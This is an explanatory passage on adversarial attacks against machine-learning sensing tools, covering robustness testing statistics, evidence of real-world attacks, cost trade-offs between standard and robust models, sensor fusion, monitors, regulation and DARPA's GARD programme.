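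In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That is still true of a fixed procedure like AutoAttack, but an agent that reads a defence's paper and code can now write a tailored attack that works against about a third of real defences. Developers can run such an agent before publishing to find defences that are not ready, but a defence that survives still needs to be tested by human attackers.

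### Three hundred trials without a failure

Engineers often test equipment by running it many times under normal conditions and counting the failures. If a tool fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a tool fails at least 1% of the time, it has less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any other number of trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 divided by that number.

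The trials have to be independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the tool. Three hundred video frames from one drive past one sign are closer to a single trial than to 300. Finding rare failures also takes a great many trials. Carlini and colleagues point out in the 2019 guide that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

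Even a perfect score on random tests does not show how a network will handle inputs that an attacker selects. In the earlier example with 150,528 input values, an attacker succeeds on the first try, while no realistic number of random changes of the same size would produce a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to a test that uses an attack. If PGD fails on every one of 300 randomly chosen pictures, it probably works on fewer than 1% of pictures of that kind, but this estimate doesn't apply to attacks nobody has tried.

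### Probabilistic robustness

Random testing is still the right approach to some questions, and researchers have a measure for it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of a model f at an input x with correct label y as

PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y

where δ is a random perturbation from a stated distribution within the budget. Robust accuracy asks whether any perturbation in the budget changes the answer, while probabilistic robustness asks how often a random one does.

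The three-input model, without rounding, shows how worst-case and probabilistic robustness differ. At the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), with a budget of 0.05, an adversarial example exists, so the model fails the worst-case test. If each input moves up or down by exactly 0.05 at random, only one of the eight combinations changes the label, so probabilistic robustness is 87.5%. If each input moves by a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05, the label changes one time in 36, so probabilistic robustness is 97.2%. The model, input and budget are the same in all three cases, so a probabilistic score means little unless the distribution behind it resembles the disturbances the tool will meet. For instance, a high score under random pixel noise is not evidence of robustness to fog.

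The measure suits disturbances that nobody controls, such as sensor noise or vibration, when the user can tolerate a small, known rate of error. An operator of a satellite that maps crops might reasonably accept one error in a thousand from sensor noise, and would gain little by giving up clean accuracy to protect against perturbations that would almost never occur by chance. The insurer in the earlier example can't rely on a low rate of random error, because the people sending the images can search for one that gets their claim paid.

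PRBench compares how well training methods protect against attacks and against random disturbances, using 229 models and seven image datasets. Adversarial training generally improved both kinds of robustness, though it lowered clean accuracy somewhat. In most cases it also raised probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, which kept clean accuracy higher but protected less against attacks. A developer who trains against the worst case therefore usually gets resistance to random disturbances as well, but Zhang and colleagues found that training against random disturbances doesn't usually give resistance to the worst case.

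## Deciding whether to field a learned sensing tool

A low rate of random error may not be good enough if someone would look for the inputs that cause errors. Before fielding a sensing tool, an organisation has to work out who could alter the tool's inputs, what they would gain, whether they could achieve the same thing more easily another way, how much harm an error would do and how it would be detected. The answers can differ completely between two tools built on the same network.

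| Tool | Who could alter the input | What they would gain | Easier means | What could catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite mapping crops for a yield forecast | Almost nobody with a reason to | Little | Not needed | The next image of the same field |
| Insurer's check on medical images | The person sending the claim | Payment, repeatedly | Exaggerating the diagnosis | A specialist who looks at the picture |
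| Stop-sign reader in a car | Any passer-by | Usually nothing | Knocking the sign over | A map, other sensors, the driver |
| Aircraft searching for missile launchers | The enemy | The launcher survives | Netting, decoys, a barn | Other sensors, an analyst |

### The knocked-over stop sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would need a tiny perturbation, and could not find a compelling real case in which the change had to be undetectable. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a re-filmed television screen. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can draw the picture from scratch. A thief can show anything to a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition. Most defence papers instead assumed an attacker who can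 make only slight changes to an input that someone else chose.

The best-known example of an attack is making cars miss a stop sign. An attacker can do this by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so developers already have to make cars safe when a sign is missing. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

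The argument is strong for signs, though a fallen sign is easy to notice and repair, while a subtle alteration might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker may want deniability or more time before discovery. Their argument also depends on how much effort and expertise a computed attack took in 2018, and AI agents can now write some digital attacks themselves. Physical attacks still require someone to make and test an object.

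*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that once an attacker has broken into the computer running an AI system, ordinary cyberattacks are often more practical than computed adversarial attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the same point about medicine, where an intruder who wants to change a diagnosis could edit the patient's record. This argument doesn't apply to Finlayson and colleagues' insurance example, in which the attacker already controls the image.

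### The search for real attacks

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for incidents involving adversarial examples and found none. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The group looked closely at a small share of the rest and found evasion tricks that were decades old. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

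In a 2021 competition, teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners submitted last, so the number of queries was a poor measure of human effort.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that people often cite as real-world attacks on machine learning. Three of them concern evasion of a detector or an identity check:

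- **Cylance.** The company's antivirus product contained a list of features typical of harmless software. Anyone with a copy could extract the list and add those features to a malicious file, which the product then passed as safe. Outsiders found the flaw and told the company.
- **Proofpoint.** The company's spam filter left information about its scores in the emails it processed. Outsiders used this to train a surrogate model and then evaded the real one. Other parts of the filter still worked.
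- **A Chinese tax office.** Criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million through false invoices.

Only the tax fraud is a documented crime with a known loss, and it wasn't an adversarial example in the sense used here, because a convincing fake face could also mislead a person. Deliberate evasion of learned filters is common, but there is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a computed perturbation against a fielded sensor. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still repeated the finding that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on systems that detect network intrusions.

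This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because incident databases contain only what people notice and report, and a successful adversarial example would look like an ordinary mistake in most logs. Armed forces also have reasons to keep such incidents secret. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### Where an opponent is expected

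Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute argues in AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security* that defence can't rely on attacks being rare, as one might hope in everyday life, because the other side has the time, energy and ability to develop them. Armed forces also want to send autonomous machines into the areas most dangerous for soldiers, which tend to be where the enemy controls the surroundings. The article gives reasons to think enemies have the motive and opportunity to attack, but it documents no enemy attack, so it doesn't show how often attacks happen.

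*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Defense Department by the research organisation RAND, considers a scenario in which one side searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals while the other side tries to hide it. It finds that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver, and ordinary methods are cheaper and more effective.

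The reassurance doesn't come from secrecy. The RAND team trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with FGSM, varying what Red knew.

| What Red knew | Accuracy left (73% without attack) |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Blue gained only ten points by hiding everything from Red. The test used one small network and one simple attack, which can't give reliable figures for a military system, and Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend that the department repeat it on its own models. Their case for a low risk depends instead on how Red would deliver an attack. Red can't easily insert pixels into a distant aircraft's camera, and if it has broken into Blue's network, it can do worse things. Red therefore has to alter the object or the signal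 physically.

The study covers only hiding, and the team left decoys, which Red could build to produce false detections, for later work. The study also compares computed attacks with ordinary methods as they are now, and the result can change. Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against robust models, expect that adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest way to attack an organisation that keeps fixing its other weaknesses. Their exceptions to that advice are banks, companies whose models go into other people's products, and governments, whose opponents have the resources to try many methods at once.

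The two positions disagree less than they seem to. If an opponent is expected, an attack on the tool is likely, but netting and decoys are still the obvious first choice. A computed pattern becomes attractive when it can do something they can't, such as hide a vehicle that has to keep moving, or when one design works on hundreds of vehicles.

### A choice between two models

Suppose an organisation has to choose between two image classifiers. The standard one labels 84% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0% of attacked ones. The robust one scores 79.7% and 62.3%, which are the figures Reznik and colleagues gave for a large adversarially trained network on ImageNet. If attackers alter a share q of all inputs, the overall accuracies are

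standard: 0.84 × (1 − q)

robust: 0.797 × (1 − q) + 0.623 × q

The robust model loses 4.3 points on ordinary inputs and gains 62.3 points on attacked ones. The two come out equal when 0.043 × (1 − q) = 0.623 × q, which gives

q = 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.623) ≈ 6.5%

If 1% of 10,000 pictures are attacked, the standard model makes about 1,684 errors and the robust one about 2,047. If 10% are attacked, the standard model makes 2,440 errors and the robust one 2,204.

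Errors rarely all cost the same. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model should have refused. An ordinary borrower may repay it, or a court may recover some of the money, whereas a fraudster may have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. If an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

q = 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.623k)

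| Cost of an error under attack, compared with an ordinary error | Share of attacked inputs above which the robust model is better |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 41% |
| The same | 6.5% |
| 10 times | 0.69%, or 1 in 146 |
| 100 times | 0.069%, or 1 in 1,450 |
| 1,000 times | 0.0069%, or 1 in 14,500 |

Missing a missile launcher could easily do a thousand times as much harm as mistaking a lorry for one, so a military buyer may prefer the robust model even if attacks are very rare. A company that sorts holiday photographs would have reason to prefer it only if it expected attacks on a large part of its input.

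The break-even point depends on the models' accuracy as well as the costs. The best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey scores 91.0%. If the organisation could use that model instead, the robust model would be 11.3 points less accurate on ordinary inputs, and with equal costs the break-even point would rise to about 15%. Bunzel compares this kind of loss to an insurance premium, which may be acceptable at 2 points but could make a model unusable at 10.

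Both figures for attacked pictures also assume an attacker who has full access and stays within 4/255 per pixel. If attackers have to rely on transfer and fool the standard model on only 30% of the pictures it would otherwise label correctly, its accuracy on attacked pictures is 58.8%, not zero. With equal costs, the break-even point is then between 17% and 55%, depending on how well the same attacks work on the robust model. If attackers use a sticker or a radar reflector that the robust model wasn't trained on, its accuracy under attack may fall below 62.3%. If it fell to 10%, the robust model would be worth having only if more than 30% of inputs were attacked.

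Raff and colleagues' own formula favors robust models slightly more, because it assumes that attacks on them never work. If a standard model has 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs are attacked, the formula requires a robust model to have at least 94.05% accuracy. With the figures above, it would put the break-even point at 5.1%. They then add the extra cost of training, which raises that point.

The hardest number to supply is q, which may change over time. An enemy might leave a detector alone for a year and then attack almost every important input on one day. The yearly average would be tiny, and it would be wrong to use it in the formula.

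### Second sensors and consistency checks

Neither model is good enough alone for a task where one error can kill someone. The standard model always fails under attack, and the robust one still gets more than a third of attacked pictures wrong. Safety therefore depends heavily on the rest of the system.

A second sensor helps because a pattern that misleads a camera may do nothing to a radar. Suppose one measure hides a vehicle from the camera 80% of the time and another hides it from the radar 30% of the time. If the two are independent and either sensor can raise the alarm, the vehicle goes undetected 24% of the time. The RAND team's key findings include combining sensors to reduce the risk further.

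Two sensors may not give independent protection, because a network that combines them may have learned to depend mainly on one. An attack on that sensor is then enough to mislead the network. When Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked thermal cameras, adding ordinary images barely helped the detectors, and their stereo patterns affected a system that also had lidar.

No rule for combining two sensors is best against both hidden vehicles and decoys. If either sensor can raise the alarm, a decoy needs to fool only one. If attacks of both kinds fool one sensor 80% of the time and the other 30% of the time, independently, a decoy would cause a false alarm 86% of the time. Requiring both sensors to agree would cut that to 24%, but would raise the chance that a hidden vehicle escapes from 24% to 86%.

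Software can also check a reading against earlier frames, a map or the laws of motion. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system that included tracking, planning and control. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could have reacted. Checks over time probably work better against scattered errors than against a false reading that stays consistent from frame to frame. Using earlier readings can even help an attacker, because some commercial cars remember a sign after a single detection, so a brief false detection can have a lasting effect.

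An attack's success against a model is therefore a poor guide to its success against a vehicle, and can overstate or understate it. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that research on models has developed largely separately from research on whole systems, with limited understanding of how a manipulated input affects the system as a whole. A buyer has to test the complete tool, not only its model.

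### Monitors, audits and reviewers

An input monitor is meant to flag suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the result. The phishing company did this when it sent uncertain cases to experts. That works for strange inputs that the model classifies with low confidence, but a computed perturbation can produce a wrong answer with high confidence, as it did with the panda. Other monitors are trained to recognise altered pictures. According to Gilmer and colleagues, these can work against an attacker who has to commit to a method first. Adaptive attacks can evade them, and Carlini and Wagner defeated several monitors this way.

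Limiting what attackers can learn is sometimes more effective. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers that mix learned models with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts. The filter's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. An operator can also require users to register, and can retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. These measures suit online services better than a street camera, which has no registered users. Limiting trial queries also doesn't stop a transfer attack, which needs none.

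Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of decisions by careful labelling, whether or not anyone expects an attack. This puts an upper limit on q, the missing attack rate. By the rule of three, if no attack appears in the sample, the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of inputs checked. With 46 random inputs and no attack, the organisation could therefore conclude with 95% confidence that q is below about 6.5%. If errors under attack did 100 times as much harm, it would need about 4,350 such inputs. The estimate applies only to the period sampled, and only if the checkers would recognise an altered input.

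Human review works best where people can read the input easily and have time to look. In the RAND scenario, Blue's analysts can review only a small share of the sensor data, so they look only at the tool's positive detections. If Red hides a launcher successfully, the tool reports nothing and no analyst checks the image. Decoys do reach the analysts, and enough of them could take up so much of the analysts' time that Blue would have to ignore the tool. Reviewing a random sample of the images in which the tool found nothing would help catch hidden launchers but add to the workload. Reviewers may also be unable to tell what a radar image shows.

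Reviewers are more likely to catch obvious alterations, but only if they are watching. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition, and point out that any guard who sees it will know the wearer is trying to hide.

Once an attack is found, it still has to be countered. The RAND team draws a lesson from the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which both sides' equipment failed often and the advantage went to the side that noticed the failures and replaced the equipment faster. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, distributing a software update takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. The time needed to notice the attack varies most, since it depends on luck and on how often somebody makes spot checks.

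### A narrower operating domain

An organisation can also restrict the conditions in which it uses the tool. Shaya's radar network was far less accurate in new kinds of scene than in those it had trained on, so using such a tool only in familiar kinds of scene would prevent many errors.

One example, from November 2026, involved Waymo's driverless cars and no attacker. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

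The pause removed the cars from the conditions in which they had failed, while the service continued. But it came after the failures, and restricting the cars by type of road is imprecise, because construction crews close city streets too. A narrower domain also does little against a deliberate attack, since an attacker can act wherever the tool is allowed to work.

### What the rules require

The clearest legal requirement is in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, including adversarial examples, which the article explicitly mentions. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, test method or minimum robust accuracy.

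The high-risk uses include safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport, robot-assisted surgery and remote biometric identification, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The duties were due to apply to the first large group of systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). It also moved the deadline for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers these changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time.

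Two of the main uses of learned sensing fall largely outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The Act does not cover military systems, and it leaves the detailed requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws on those products. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025.

In the United States, the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against adaptive opponents who take countermeasures. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't require a particular robustness score. The Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance for medical devices lists model evasion among the threats that manufacturers should consider in their security documents.

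The technical standards are mostly voluntary. ISO/IEC 24029 describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, including formal methods that produce certificates. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. NIST's 2025 report classifies attacks and defences but sets no pass mark. A developer can therefore follow all three without showing that a tool would withstand any particular attack.

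The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that US Air Force testers add attacks on the AI component to their usual security tests. It also calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Cyber defence can help prevent tampering with stored data and theft of models, but it doesn't stop somebody from altering the scene the sensor observes.

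### What GARD delivered

The largest public effort to turn this research into usable defences was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It set out to develop a theory of the weakness and defences that would work against broad categories of attack, since existing ones tended to stop only particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four public results:

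- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of software for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a set of images for testing how well physical patches work on object detectors
- a self-study course from Google Research with simple practice defences, apparently the one that supplied the textbook defences for *AutoAdvExBench*.

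All four help people test or learn, and none is a general defence. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said in March 2024 that GARD had also built state-of-the-art defences against noise patterns and physical attacks. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that some of the tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office for use across the department. The programme had requested $10 million for its last year, fiscal 2024. The article names no fielded system that uses the defences and gives no test results for them.

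Bruce Draper, who ran GARD after its founder Hava Siegelmann, told Communications of the ACM that nothing had yet happened in the real world to give him nightmares. He thought that very likely no single defence would solve the problem, and that the aim was to make learned systems very difficult to fool.
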